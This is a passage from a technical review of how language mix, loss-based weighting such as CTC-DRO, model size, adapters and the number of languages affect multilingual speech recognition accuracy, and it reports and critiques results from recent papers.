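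Keren and colleagues justify the choice by the need to handle unfamiliar audio, and a separate test supports their concern. They trained one model on MMS-Lab alone and another on every corpus except FLEURS. On FLEURS, the first had a CER of 35.7% and the second 21.0%, although MMS-Lab contains all of the FLEURS languages. A model that also trained on FLEURS had a CER of 12.0%. The first model had less data as well as less variety, but the gap is large enough to suggest that relying heavily on a single corpus is risky.

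Averaged over the six corpora, the chosen setting and uniform sampling differ by only 0.1 points. An average over languages would have favoured uniform sampling, so the decision depended on which average the team preferred. In this sweep, Meta varied the language mix in fine-tuning but not in pre-training.

### Testing the mix at each stage

*GigaAM Multilingual* (Kuzmenko, Maximenko and colleagues, 2026) tested both stages separately. The team, at the Russian company SaluteDevices, wanted better recognition of Kazakh, Kyrgyz and Uzbek. They pre-trained a 600-million-parameter encoder on 2 million hours of untranscribed audio in more than 70 languages. Per-language weights would have been unreliable for the rarest languages, so they grouped the languages into five clusters, based on which ones tended to occur in the same recordings, and set a weight for each cluster.

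Under natural sampling, the Central Asian cluster made up 8% of the pre-training examples. Raising this to 25% reduced mean WER from 9.4% to 8.5% on Kyrgyz, from 12.3% to 11.4% on Kazakh and from 10.5% to 9.7% on Uzbek. Russian barely changed, from 4.6% to 4.7%, while English worsened from 14.4% to 15.4%. In another run, the researchers kept the Central Asian share at 25% but took more of it from the largest cluster and less from the second-largest. English recovered to 14.6%, Russian rose to 4.9%, and the three target languages lost 0.1 or 0.2 points of their improvement.

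These gains remained after fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning already gave every language an equal share. Balancing the languages at that stage had therefore not made up for the uneven mix in the earlier one. Tripling the cluster's share also added only mild repetition. With about 5.5 million hours of audio processed in total, the model went through the cluster's recordings eight or nine times instead of about three.

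Kuzmenko and colleagues compared three ways of sampling the same transcribed recordings for fine-tuning. The first was natural sampling, and the second gave each of the five languages an equal share. The third, which they call domain-aware, also set weights for the sources within each language. The table shows word error rates on Common Voice and on the company's own recordings of everyday speech. The natural shares are based on the hours reported in the paper.

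| Language | Natural share | Common Voice: natural | Common Voice: equal | Common Voice: domain-aware | Own tests: natural | Own tests: equal | Own tests: domain-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53% | 19.6% | 21.1% | 21.5% | – | – | – |
| Russian | 12% | 6.0% | 6.2% | 5.1% | 6.0% | 6.2% | 6.0% |
| Kazakh | 20% | 15.3% | 13.6% | 13.8% | 18.0% | 17.4% | 15.8% |
| Kyrgyz | 14% | 11.2% | 10.5% | 10.2% | 11.4% | 11.2% | 9.8% |
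| Uzbek | 1% | 13.0% | 8.9% | 9.2% | 15.5% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Comparing natural with equal shares isolates the effect of the language mix about as well as any experiment in this field. Uzbek's share rose about 17-fold, and its WER fell by 4.1 points on Common Voice, 3.4 on FLEURS and 2.7 on the company's own recordings. English lost more than half of its share, and its WER rose by 1.5 points on Common Voice and 2.1 on FLEURS. Kazakh improved a little even though its share hardly changed. It may have benefited from the additional data in Uzbek and Kyrgyz, which are related languages, or from the reduction in English.

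Domain-aware sampling shows that the mix of real and synthetic speech within a language can matter as much as the balance between languages. About 80% of the Kazakh hours and 88% of the Kyrgyz hours were synthetic speech generated from web text. On everyday speech, giving the languages equal shares lowered the WER by 0.6 points for Kazakh and 0.2 for Kyrgyz. Reweighting the sources within each language lowered it by a further 1.6 and 1.4 points. Uzbek, which had no synthetic speech, gained almost nothing from the reweighting.

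Uzbek had 585 hours of transcribed speech, more than ten times Meta's threshold for a high-resource language. It was under-represented despite having plenty of recordings. Such languages are the easiest to rebalance because training can sample their recordings much more often before repetition becomes a problem. A language with five hours might gain less.

*Advancing LLM-based phoneme-to-grapheme for multilingual speech recognition* (2026) tested the language mix in only one part of a recogniser. The system first converts speech into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, and a large language model then converts the phonemes into written text. The researchers trained the language model by two methods, each with and without extra sampling of the low-resource languages. Extra sampling reduced mean WER from 8.45% to 7.61% with one method and from 9.64% to 7.66% with the other. WER for Tatar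 fell from 16.4% to 13.3% and from 20.7% to 14.3%, respectively, while results for English, Spanish, French and Italian changed little.

Unequal shares of training data can therefore cause spelling errors even when the system has identified the sounds. Rebalancing did not fully remove the disadvantage. An older type of system, with a separate pronunciation dictionary for each language, had a mean WER of 6.56% and did well on Tatar and Kyrgyz. Its developers could supply knowledge of each language directly, so it depended less on how often examples appeared in the training data.

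### Systems that change several things at once

Other recent systems combine a more even language mix with new data or other changes, so their results show that the combination works but usually not how much the mix contributed.

*Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's speech recogniser and translator for 25 European languages. English has about 285,000 hours of transcribed speech and Ukrainian has 790. The developers balanced the corpora within each language and then balanced the languages, using an exponent of 0.5 for both steps. Meta used the reverse order for XLS-R. With NVIDIA's order, a language's share depends on its total hours, regardless of which corpora they come from. This reduces the ratio of English to Ukrainian transcribed speech from about 360 to 19. NVIDIA did not train a version with natural sampling, so the benefit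 of balancing the languages is unknown.

After pre-training, Sekoyan and colleagues fine-tuned the model for 10,000 more steps. They selected 200 hours for each language and task, taking the best recordings where they could, and gave the languages equal weight within each group of tasks. Mean WER on FLEURS fell from 11.0% to 8.7%, and to 8.4% in a second version that moved gradually from the old mix to the new one. But on CoVoST2, a collection of less carefully controlled recordings, WER rose from 8.3% to 10.3% with the sudden change and to 8.9% with the gradual one. Sekoyan and colleagues suspect that the clean fine-tuning data biased the model towards clear speech.

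The improvement on FLEURS is weak evidence about the effect of the language mix, because the new stage also brought better transcripts, different corpora and further training. For most of the languages, over 95% of the original transcribed speech came from the European Parliament, and the fine-tuning was designed partly to reduce this share. The training data also include FLEURS recordings, which the gradual version sampled increasingly often. English also remained dominant. It was one of four equally weighted groups, and transcription of the other 24 languages was another, so half of all the transcription examples were in English.

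The evidence is clearer for Tamil in Singapore. In *Polyglot-Lion*, Dang and Ngo (2026) fine-tuned two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR on 783 hours of English, Mandarin, Tamil and Malay, repeating recordings until each language supplied a quarter of the utterances. The larger model's WER on Common Voice Tamil fell from 140.0% to 39.2%, with no loss on English or Mandarin. Dang and Ngo call the Tamil results the most striking evidence that balancing works, and write that comparing their models with the originals isolates the effect of their balanced recipe.

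Balancing the languages cannot explain the improvement in Tamil, because it left Tamil's share of the training data almost unchanged. According to the paper's data table, Tamil already had 120,554 of the 479,364 training utterances (25.1%) before any repetition. Judging by its error rate, the original model could barely transcribe Tamil, and fine-tuning gave it 216 hours of transcribed Tamil. The new training data are a much more likely cause of the improvement, though reweighting the four Tamil corpora may also have helped.

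Of the four languages, only Malay's share rose substantially, from 4.3% of utterances to 25%. The larger model's WER fell from 39.0% to 21.5% on one Malay test and from 10.9% to 10.0% on the other. Balancing may have contributed, but Dang and Ngo did not fine-tune a model on the same recordings in their natural proportions for comparison.

Meng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dolphin-CN-Dialect*, apply the same sampling rule to Chinese dialects, with an unstated exponent between 0 and 1. They report that accuracy on dialects improved by 38% compared with the earlier Dolphin model, that overall CER fell by a relative 16.3%, and that standard Mandarin lost only about 0.2%. They credit these gains to the sampling, but the new model also has a vocabulary of 18,173 tokens instead of 40,000, writes Chinese character by character, and was trained on additional data. That data includes KeSpeech,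 a collection of regional speech that is also used as one of the tests.

Balancing could be easier for dialects than for separate languages, because many dialects share a writing system and much of their vocabulary with Mandarin, so training on one is more likely to help another. Even so, the larger version of the new model had a CER of 2.0% on speech from Tianjin, near Beijing, and 20.7% on Minnan, which is much further from Mandarin. Meng and colleagues describe natural and uniform sampling as baselines but give no error rates for either. A second training run of the new model with natural sampling would have shown how much of the 38% came from the mix.

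## Experiments that weight languages by their errors

Sampling by hours gives the most help to the languages with the fewest recordings, which may not be the ones on which a model makes the most errors. *CTC-DRO* reports an experiment in which a recogniser fine-tuned on one hour of transcribed speech in each of six languages had a CER of 0.2% on English and 49.4% on Cantonese. The hours of transcribed speech were equal, so they cannot explain the gap. Other methods measure the model's loss or errors on each language during training and give more weight to the languages on which it does badly. These methods have lowered errors on the hardest languages, often at the expense of easier ones, including some with very little speech.

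### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a model can do badly on a language with a small share without raising the average much. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_l L_l(\theta)$$

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave a practical algorithm for this. In speech recognition, each language is a group with a weight $q_l$, and the weights add up to 1. The algorithm repeats three steps:

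1. Calculate the loss $L_l$ for each language in the current batch.
2. Multiply each language's weight by $\exp(\eta_q L_l)$, where $\eta_q$ controls how fast the weights change, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Take a gradient step on the weighted loss, $\sum_l q_l L_l$.

The original tests of group DRO used images and text, usually with four or six groups and never more than 64. On a set of celebrity photographs in which blond men were the rarest group, accuracy on the worst group was 47.8% with ordinary training, 83.3% with equal sampling of the groups and 88.9% with group DRO. On a text task, equal sampling did slightly worse than ordinary training on the worst group (64.8% against 66.4%), while group DRO reached 77.7%. Group size was therefore a poor guide to how much weight a group needed.

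Group DRO did not help with the photographs when the network could memorise its training examples. The training loss was then close to zero for every group, so group DRO had almost no differences in loss to base its weights on, and accuracy on the worst group was 41.1% with or without it. The method worked only when the researchers stopped training early or added a strong penalty on large parameters. A recogniser that makes many passes over one hour of speech could have the same problem, with a low training loss on a language but many errors on new recordings. Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding $C/\sqrt{n}$ to each group's loss, where $n$ is the number of examples and $C$ is a constant. This gives small groups extra weight because models overfit them more, and it further improved accuracy on the worst group.

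### Why group DRO fails with CTC

Group DRO works only if a higher loss means worse recognition. With CTC, the loss also depends on the length of the recording, because CTC multiplies one probability per slice of audio. Suppose a model gives the correct symbol a probability of 0.9 in each of $D$ slices. If we count only the most likely slice-by-slice sequence, the loss is $-D \ln 0.9$, or about $0.105\,D$.

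In one of the CTC-DRO language sets, recordings average 2.6 seconds in Min Nan (Taiwanese Southern Min) and 12.6 seconds in Romanian. At 50 slices per second, the losses would be about 14 and 66, even if the model were equally confident in both languages. In practice, group DRO gave a large weight to Spanish, which had many long recordings, even though its error rate was among the lowest.

Losses also differ because some languages have noisier recordings or less predictable spelling, and more training cannot remove that part of the loss. If one language's loss stays above the others', its weight keeps growing. If two languages have constant losses of 300 and 200 and $\eta_q = 10^{-4}$, the ratio of their weights grows by about 1% at each update. After 500 updates, the first language has 99.3% of the weight and the model hardly learns from the second.

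Dividing the loss by length does not solve the problem. On the set with Min Nan and Romanian, one group DRO model had a CER of 86.6% on its worst language. This rose to 91.5% when the researchers divided each loss by the number of slices, and to 170.7% when they divided by the number of characters. Dividing by length also shrinks the gradients of long recordings the most, so the model learns less from the recordings that contain the most speech.

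### The two repairs in CTC-DRO

CTC-DRO first changes the batches so that each contains about 50 seconds of audio in a single language, whether in many short recordings or a few long ones. It adds up the losses in each batch instead of averaging them, which makes the totals more comparable across languages. It updates the language weights only after processing at least one batch from every language.

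The second repair changes how the weights grow. The software multiplies each weight by

$$\exp\left(\frac{\eta_q L_l}{q_l + \alpha}\right)$$

so a language that already has a large weight gets a smaller increase. The constant $\alpha$ controls the strength of this effect. If the losses stayed constant, the weights would settle where $q_l + \alpha$ is proportional to $L_l$. For losses of 300 and 200, that gives weights of 62% and 38% with $\alpha = 0.1$, or 80% and 20% with $\alpha = 1$. As $\alpha$ becomes very large, the rule turns back into group DRO.

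The researchers removed each repair in turn on a set of six languages that included Japanese. Mean CER was 24.3% with both repairs, 29.5% without the length-matched batches and 97.9% without the smoother update. Group DRO, which has neither repair, had a mean CER of 29.2%. Removing only the smoother update did more harm than removing both repairs, probably because the length-matched batches use summed losses, which are larger than averaged ones and make the weights grow out of control sooner.

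### Results on five sets of languages

The researchers drew five sets of six languages from ML-SUPERB 2.0. Each set had two languages that an earlier model had recognised very well, two that it had recognised very badly and two in between. Every language had one hour of training speech and ten minutes of test speech. For the first two sets, the researchers also trained models on all the speech in the benchmark for those languages, so the amount of training speech varied by language.

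They fine-tuned XLS-R and MMS, a similar encoder that Meta pre-trained on 491,000 hours of speech in 1,406 languages. The baselines used the same length-matched batches but did not weight the languages. The table shows the CER of the worst-performing language and the mean CER across all six.

| Set and hours | Encoder | Worst: baseline | Worst: group DRO | Worst: CTC-DRO | Mean: baseline | Mean: group DRO | Mean: CTC-DRO |
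|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, equal | MMS | 60.8% (Min Nan) | 86.6% | 56.8% | 23.4% | 30.5% | 22.9% |
| 1, equal | XLS-R | 64.9% (Mandarin) | 78.4% | 57.6% | 25.2% | 30.0% | 22.5% |
| 2, equal | MMS | 49.4% (Cantonese) | 55.5% | 44.4% | 15.8% | 20.7% | 15.0% |
| 2, equal | XLS-R | 68.8% (Cantonese) | 58.8% | 45.0% | 19.0% | 21.6% | 15.8% |
| 3, equal | MMS | 34.2% (Korean) | 34.0% | 31.3% | 16.1% | 22.0% | 15.3% |
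| 3, equal | XLS-R | 33.2% (Khmer) | 38.0% | 32.2% | 17.0% | 25.1% | 17.7% |
| 4, equal | MMS | 24.0% (Sindhi) | 21.8% | 18.4% | 14.4% | 14.9% | 12.9% |
| 4, equal | XLS-R | 29.7% (Urdu) | 25.6% | 24.2% | 14.6% | 18.6% | 13.7% |
| 5, equal | MMS | 90.0% (Japanese) | 62.2% | 57.5% | 26.0% | 29.2% | 24.3% |
| 5, equal | XLS-R | 114.8% (Japanese) | 92.9% | 71.5% | 29.9% | 36.8% | 23.8% |
| 1, unequal | MMS | 67.5% (Min Nan) | 96.3% | 62.8% | 25.6% | 37.8% | 22.8% |
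| 1, unequal | XLS-R | 92.1% (Mandarin) | 90.8% | 67.5% | 35.6% | 38.1% | 26.9% |
| 2, unequal | MMS | 66.9% (Cantonese) | 105.4% | 48.1% | 19.5% | 38.8% | 16.4% |
| 2, unequal | XLS-R | 97.2% (Cantonese) | 102.9% | 51.4% | 28.0% | 44.0% | 18.8% |

CTC-DRO lowered the worst-language CER in all 14 comparisons with the baseline and the mean CER in 13. The largest relative reductions, 47.1% for the worst language and 32.9% for the mean, both come from XLS-R on set 2 with unequal hours. An earlier version of the paper gave larger figures. Group DRO raised the mean every time. CTC-DRO added about 1% to the training time.

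Most of these figures come from a single training run. The researchers repeated the equal-hours experiment four times on sets 1 and 3, where the gains had been smallest. With XLS-R, the average worst-language CER fell from 76.4% to 58.6% on set 1, where all four runs improved, but rose from 33.2% to 34.7% on set 3, where only two did.

The results also depend heavily on the settings. The researchers tried six combinations of $\eta_q$ and $\alpha$ and kept the one that performed best on its worst language in the development recordings. For XLS-R on set 5, the best combination had a CER of 77.1% on Japanese development recordings, and the other five were above 105%. The researchers tuned only the learning rate for the baselines, so some of CTC-DRO's advantage may come from having more models to choose from.

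### Which languages lose accuracy

With equal hours, CTC-DRO raised the error rate in 34 of the 60 combinations of language and encoder, and lowered it in 24. On set 5 with MMS, Japanese improved greatly, but the other five languages all got worse, and their mean CER rose from 13.2% to 17.6%. Hebrew, already the second-worst language, had the largest increase, from 30.2% to 39.2%. The trade-off was smaller with unequal hours, where error rates fell in 18 of 24 combinations.

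Set 1 also gives some direct evidence that unequal data can reduce accuracy. Min Nan was the only language in the set with no additional recordings. When the others received more, Min Nan's baseline CER rose from 60.8% to 67.5% with MMS and from 60.8% to 78.3% with XLS-R. CTC-DRO reduced these to 62.8% and 67.5%, still above the 60.8% seen with equal hours. The MMS result is more reliable, because the XLS-R figures varied a lot between runs.

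The largest test of CTC-DRO covered 18 languages. With XLS-R and unequal training hours per language, CTC-DRO lowered the CER of the worst language from 95.5% to 72.9% and the mean from 28.2% to 25.4%, but CER rose for 13 of the 18 languages. Mandarin improved from 75.7% to 56.3%, while Swati, a language of southern Africa, went from 7.5% to 26.4%, and Guarani, from South America, from 9.4% to 21.1%. Those two languages each had recordings from only one corpus, while English had nine. The baseline had recognised Swati and Guarani well, so CTC-DRO gave them little weight. Weighting by loss can thus take training away from low-resource languages that the model already recognises well.

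The method may also become harder to tune as the number of languages grows. If losses stayed constant, the formula for the settled weights implies that a language's weight would shrink towards zero whenever its loss was below a fraction

$$\frac{K\alpha}{1 + K\alpha}$$

of the average, where $K$ is the number of languages. With $\alpha = 0.1$, this fraction is 38% for 6 languages, 64% for 18 and 99% for 1,000. Developers would need to reduce $\alpha$ as they added languages, or nearly every language with below-average loss would eventually lose its weight. Losses change during training, so the weights may never get that far. But one of the six settings for 18 languages did fail completely with MMS and unequal hours, with a mean CER of 107.4% on development recordings.

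CTC-DRO affects only fine-tuning. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) applies a related method to pre-training, weighting sets of prediction targets instead of languages. Of the paper's five languages, Portuguese had the least fine-tuning speech (161 hours) and improved the most.

### Languages with faulty transcripts

Training cannot fully remove the loss caused by wrong transcripts, so methods that respond to loss may give those transcripts too much weight. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) demonstrated a similar problem with a model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Forms of DRO that weight individual examples, without knowing which group each belongs to, did worse than ordinary training and gave unstable results until the researchers removed the roughly 1,000 examples with the highest losses from the 5,049 used for training.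 When they then reversed 20% of the remaining labels, the results of ordinary training worsened only slightly, and those of DRO worsened much more. Their solution is to ignore the small fraction of examples with the highest losses in each batch.

Group DRO and CTC-DRO are less sensitive to a few bad transcripts because they use the total or average loss for a language, but this does not help if the language's transcripts are bad throughout. Min Nan and Cantonese, often the worst-performing languages in sets 1 and 2, come from collections in which Lau and colleagues found serious faults.

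Common Voice gives Min Nan transcripts in two scripts, but those in set 1 average 3.4 characters, too short for most words to appear in both, so somebody had probably removed one of the scripts. Such short transcripts still inflate the CER, since one wrong character out of three makes it 33%.

For Cantonese, the equal-hours experiment used FLEURS, whose sentences are in formal written Chinese. The unequal-hours experiment added Common Voice, where most sentences are in written Cantonese, so the model had to learn two ways of writing under one language label. CTC-DRO made its largest improvement here, so inconsistent transcripts did not prevent it from helping. The researchers did not compare clean and faulty transcripts of the same language, so it is unknown how much of the weight on Cantonese was due to the inconsistency.

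### Weighting one language in Whisper

Piñeiro-Martín, García-Mateo and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Cross-entropy for Low-Resource Languages in Multilingual Speech Recognition*, tested a simpler method. They fine-tuned Whisper small on 12 hours each of Galician, Spanish, Portuguese, French, German and English. Whisper had seen little Galician in its original training, so they multiplied the loss on Galician by a weight above 1 and left the others unchanged. (Cross-entropy is the name of the usual decoder loss.)

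In one version, the weight rose steadily during the second half of training, up to 5. In the other, it followed the ratio of the Galician loss to the average loss on the other languages in the batch, normally with a minimum of 1.5. The researchers also doubled the Galician data in some runs by adding copies with altered speed, pitch, volume and noise. These are the word error rates:

| Training | Galician | Mean of the other five |
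|---|---|---|
| Original Whisper small | 41.2% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 22.6% | 11.5% |
| Fine-tuning, rising weight | 21.4% | 11.8% |
| Fine-tuning, altered copies | 21.8% | 11.3% |
| Altered copies, rising weight | 21.1% | 11.5% |
| Altered copies, loss-ratio weight | 21.6% | 11.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced nearly all of the improvement. Without the altered copies, the rising weight lowered the Galician error rate by another 1.2 points, while the Spanish error rate rose from 9.1% to 10.0%. Piñeiro-Martín and colleagues report a relative reduction of 6.69% for Galician compared with plain fine-tuning, but this includes the effect of the altered copies. Adding the weight to the copies reduced the error rate by only about 3%. The loss-ratio version did not raise the average error on the other languages, but it improved Galician by only 0.2 points, which could be chance in a test of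 1.5 hours of speech. The experiment weighted only one language, so it cannot show what happens when many are weighted at once.

### A language model that chooses the training data

In *Agentic Data Sampling Framework for Multilingual ASR via Linguistic-Aware Error-Driven Optimization*, Qian, Du and colleagues (2026) used a large language model to choose how training data was sampled and weighted. They fine-tuned Whisper medium on 12 Common Voice languages, with 50 hours of each. After each round of training, software counted errors in sounds, word endings and function words. The language model received these counts, the error rates and its own earlier choices. It then selected one existing method for each of three decisions: how often to sample each language, which recordings to use, and which tokens to emphasise or ignore.

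Every version trained on 1,200 hours of audio, counting repeats. Two passes over all the recordings gave an average error rate of 23.9%, and four random selections of 300 hours each gave 22.5%. When the language model made the four selections, the average was 19.4%, and every language had a lower error rate than with the two full passes.

Belarusian, the hardest language, improved less than many others. Its error rate fell only from 70.3% to 66.2%, while the rate for Spanish fell from 20.5% to 12.6% and for Portuguese from 18.7% to 11.6%. When the language model chose 100 hours at a time over 12 rounds, the error rate rose to 75.9% for Belarusian and from 22.3% to 24.1% for Chinese. All the languages had equal hours in fine-tuning, so the high error rate for Belarusian must have another cause, perhaps Whisper's original training.

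It is unclear how much the analysis of errors contributed. Qian and colleagues present the changing choice of methods as a sign that the language model responds to the errors. But they prompted it to prefer methods it had used less and to avoid using the same one for more than two rounds in a row, so its choices would have varied anyway. They did not compare its choices with random ones from the same list.

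Some methods on that list could limit the influence of bad transcripts. One of them, RHO-1, gives more weight to tokens on which the model's loss is much higher than a reference model's. Both models should have a high loss on a wrong word in a transcript, so RHO-1 should give that word less extra weight than a rule based on loss alone would. The researchers did not test this with transcripts they knew to be faulty.

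## Experiments that change model size, the number of languages or the supply of speech

A multilingual model might recognize low-resource languages poorly because they make up a small share of its training, because it has too few parameters for all its languages, or because they have too few recordings, however often those are sampled. Researchers have tested the last two explanations by enlarging the model, changing the number of languages it covers and adding speech. Larger models improve recognition of low-resource languages, but the proportional improvement is about the same for high-resource languages. New recordings have brought some of the largest improvements, especially when they differ in kind from the old ones.

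### Larger models on the same recordings

Chen, Tian and colleagues trained seven OWLS models, with 0.25 billion to 18 billion parameters, on the same 180,000 hours of speech for the same number of steps, so each language had the same recordings and the same share of training in every model. They report that the average WER on FLEURS for the 50 languages with the least training speech (under 35 hours each) fell from 59% with 1 billion parameters to 45% with 9 billion.

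The results for individual languages give slightly different figures. Error rates for those 50 languages average 59% at 1 billion parameters, 48% at 9 billion and 45% at 18 billion, so the lower figure probably belongs to the largest model. The table compares this group with the ten languages that had the most transcribed speech, and also lists some languages individually. For some languages, the figures are character error rates.

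| Languages | Hours of transcribed speech | 1 billion | 9 billion | 18 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten with the most speech (mean) | 1,319–73,000 | 14.8% | 11.9% | 11.6% |
| Fifty with the least (mean) | 5.5–24 | 58.7% | 48.1% | 44.8% |
| English | 73,000 | 9.7% | 8.5% | 7.7% |
| Georgian | 90 | 106.3% | 54.2% | 45.1% |
| Swahili | 12.7 | 22.5% | 18.5% | 17.6% |
| Afrikaans | 5.5 | 95.7% | 152.2% | 92.3% |

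Chen, Tian and colleagues conclude that larger models can reduce bias between languages. The gap in error rate between the low-resource and high-resource groups does shrink with model size, from 44 to 33 percentage points. But both groups improved by similar proportions, and the low-resource group's error rate is about four times that of the high-resource group at all three sizes. If a lack of parameters had hurt low-resource languages in particular, extra parameters should have reduced their error rate by a larger proportion.

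Afrikaans did not improve steadily with model size, even though the training data included 1,700 hours of its close relative Dutch. Translation from Japanese into English, for which OWLS had one hour of training data, also stayed poor at every size, while four other languages improved. Some tasks apparently have too little training data for a larger model to help.

Chen, Tian and colleagues measured errors in Japanese and Taiwanese Mandarin twice, once normally and once after converting all the text to a single phonetic script. The phonetic error rate fell little with model size, so even small models recognised the sounds fairly well. The normal error rate fell much more, from 31.0% at 1 billion parameters to 19.1% at 9 billion on Taiwanese Mandarin. The extra parameters mainly helped the models choose the right characters, so languages with simpler spelling may benefit less from larger models.

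All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the larger ones may have done better partly because they learned faster. Models learn languages with a small share of the training data more slowly, so a model that learns more from each step could make fewer errors on those languages, even if the smaller model would have caught up with more training.

### When high-resource languages lose accuracy

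In *Scaling End-to-End Models for Large-Scale Multilingual ASR*, Li, Pang and colleagues at Google (2021) examined model capacity when no language was short of speech. They used natural sampling to train joint models on 15 languages and regional varieties, each with between 7,600 and 53,500 hours of speech. For comparison, they trained a separate model of about 140 million parameters for each language.

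The separate models had a mean WER of 9.29%. A joint model with 220 million parameters did slightly worse, at 9.43%, but one with 500 million reached 9.13%. Larger models improved little on this, with 9.07% at 1 billion parameters and 9.04% at 10 billion. Sharing a small model therefore reduced accuracy somewhat for these languages, but a joint model with about a quarter of the separate models' combined 2.1 billion parameters made up the loss. The differences are small, however, and a second 500-million-parameter model with another type of decoder reached only 9.26%.

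Russian still had a higher WER in the joint model with 1 billion parameters (6.3%) than in a model trained on Russian alone (5.5%), although it had 22,800 hours of speech. Li and colleagues suspected that the cause was its share of the training data, which was about 6% under natural sampling. They raised it to 40%, gave the other languages equal shares of the rest and trained for another 130,000 steps. The Russian WER fell to 5.1%, and the mean over all 15 languages fell from 9.07% to 8.87%. They did not continue training with the old mix for comparison, but the model had already converged, so the extra steps alone are unlikely to explain the improvement. A language can therefore lose accuracy because its share of the training data is too small, even when it has plenty of recordings and the model is large.

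Larger models also learned faster. The 1-billion-parameter model reached the accuracy of the 500-million-parameter model in about a third of the training time. This supports the suspicion that some of the gains from size in OWLS come from faster learning.

### Adapters

Developers can reserve a few parameters for each language instead of enlarging the whole model. Kannan and colleagues were the first to use adapters, small modules that hold these parameters, in speech recognition. They trained their recogniser for nine Indian languages as usual, froze all its parameters and then inserted an adapter for each language after each of the eight encoder layers.

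An adapter compresses a layer's output to 256 numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to them, and expands the result to the original length. It then adds this result to the layer's output as a correction. For Tamil speech, the software applies only the Tamil adapters. Training the Tamil adapters cannot reduce accuracy on Hindi, because the shared parameters no longer change.

Each language's adapters had 2.5 million parameters, about 2% of the original 120 million. They lowered the mean WER from 23.4% to 22.6%. Kannada improved from 20.5% to 18.7%, Urdu from 17.3% to 16.0% and Bengali from 22.8% to 21.5%, while Hindi, the largest language, improved by only 0.1 points. Kannan and colleagues think that Hindi and Marathi had largely shaped the shared encoder, and that the adapters corrected it for languages with different sounds. The results fit this explanation, but Bengali was the third-largest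 language and gained more than several smaller ones, so a small share of the training data cannot be the only reason a language needed correction.

Li and colleagues tested whether reserving parameters for each language affects accuracy. After 200,000 steps, a 220-million-parameter model with separate adapters for its 15 languages had a mean WER of 10.38%. When all the languages shared the same adapters, it was 10.86%. But an ordinary model with a language label, enlarged to 220 million parameters, reached 10.37%. With the label, training seems to have divided the shared model's parameters between languages as effectively as the researchers did by assigning adapters. Adapters still have a practical advantage, since the software uses only one language's set at a time.

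All the languages in that test were high-resource. Keren and colleagues cover a wider range in comparing Omnilingual ASR with a recogniser that adds separate adapters and an output layer for each language to the 1-billion-parameter MMS encoder. With external language models to help choose words, MMS had a mean CER of 6.3% on the 102 FLEURS languages, and Omnilingual's 7B-LLM model had 6.1%. The systems differ in their training data and much else, but fine-tuning parameters for each language may have made up for much of the difference in size.

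### Training on one language at a time

A model trained on a single language uses all its parameters and training steps for that language, but gains nothing from other languages. Kannan and colleagues compared such models with a joint model of nearly the same design, with adapters added. The joint model did better on eight of the nine languages, with a mean WER of 22.6% against 27.4% for the single-language models. Urdu, which had the least training data, improved most, from 27.4% alone to 16.0% in the joint model. Kannada improved from 29.5% to 18.7%. Only Bengali did better alone, with 18.2% against 21.5%.

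The help from other languages therefore far outweighed any harm to the two smallest languages, even under natural sampling. The names and English words that the nine languages share probably made transfer easier. The language label and adapters also reduced the risk of interference.

Developers can also combine the two approaches by fine-tuning a copy of a multilingual model for each language. Keren and colleagues did this for 11 languages with 6.5 to 9.9 hours of transcribed speech each, including Asturian, Luxembourgish, Dhivehi and Ahlon, a language of Togo. They started some copies from the finished joint CTC model and others from the pre-trained encoder, which had not yet learned from any transcripts. These are the mean character error rates over the 11 languages, calculated from the individual results:

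| Encoder size | Joint CTC model | Single-language, from the joint model | Single-language, from the pre-trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 20.0% | 10.3% | 12.6% |
| 1 billion | 16.5% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 3 billion | 14.2% | 9.8% | 8.6% |

At 300 million parameters, both kinds of single-language model had lower error rates than the joint CTC model on every language. Fine-tuning a copy of the joint model on Ahlon alone reduced the CER for that language from 44.3% to 18.8%, which was also lower than the CER of the joint model with ten times as many parameters (34.6%) and of 7B-LLM (24.3%). The fine-tuned 300-million-parameter copies did better than 7B-LLM on six of the 11 languages, though the difference was tiny for Asturian and Dhivehi.

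The joint and single-language models had the same transcribed recordings of each language, so a shortage of recordings cannot explain the difference in their accuracy. The joint models had not learned all they could from the few hours available. Fine-tuning raises a language's share of the training data to 100%, lets the whole model specialise in that language, and should prevent most of the joint CTC model's wrong-script errors. The experiment cannot separate these effects.

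Eloyi, a Nigerian language, hardly benefited. At 300 million parameters its CER fell only from 33.5% to 32.5%, and the best model of any size had a CER of 29.1%. Its recordings may be too few, too difficult or badly transcribed, and neither a larger share nor a larger model would solve those problems.

These results don't show that a language with eight hours of speech would do better without other languages, because every single-language model started from Omnilingual ASR's multilingual pre-training. At 300 million parameters, starting from the joint CTC model instead of the pre-trained encoder improved accuracy on ten of the 11 languages, so the transcripts of other languages were useful too. Keren and colleagues write that starting from the CTC model was also consistently better at 1 billion parameters, but their results show it ahead on only five of the 11. At 3 billion, starting from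 the encoder was better on all 11. They trained the models that started from the encoder for 30,000 steps and the others for 5,000, which may account for some of the difference.

### Adding languages and the "curse of multilinguality"

If capacity is the limit, adding languages to a model of fixed size should eventually reduce its accuracy. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, called this the "curse of multilinguality". They trained text models of one size on 7 to 100 languages and tested how well the models could tell if one sentence follows from another. Going from 7 to 15 languages improved accuracy, especially for Swahili and Urdu, the two low-resource languages in the test. Beyond 15, accuracy declined for all languages. Overall accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100.

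A wider model with 30 languages matched the 7-language one, as expected under the capacity explanation, but a still wider model with 100 languages did not. The researchers suggest this was because they had kept the vocabulary at 150,000 tokens, which left fewer for each language. Capacity in this sense includes room in the vocabulary as well as network parameters.

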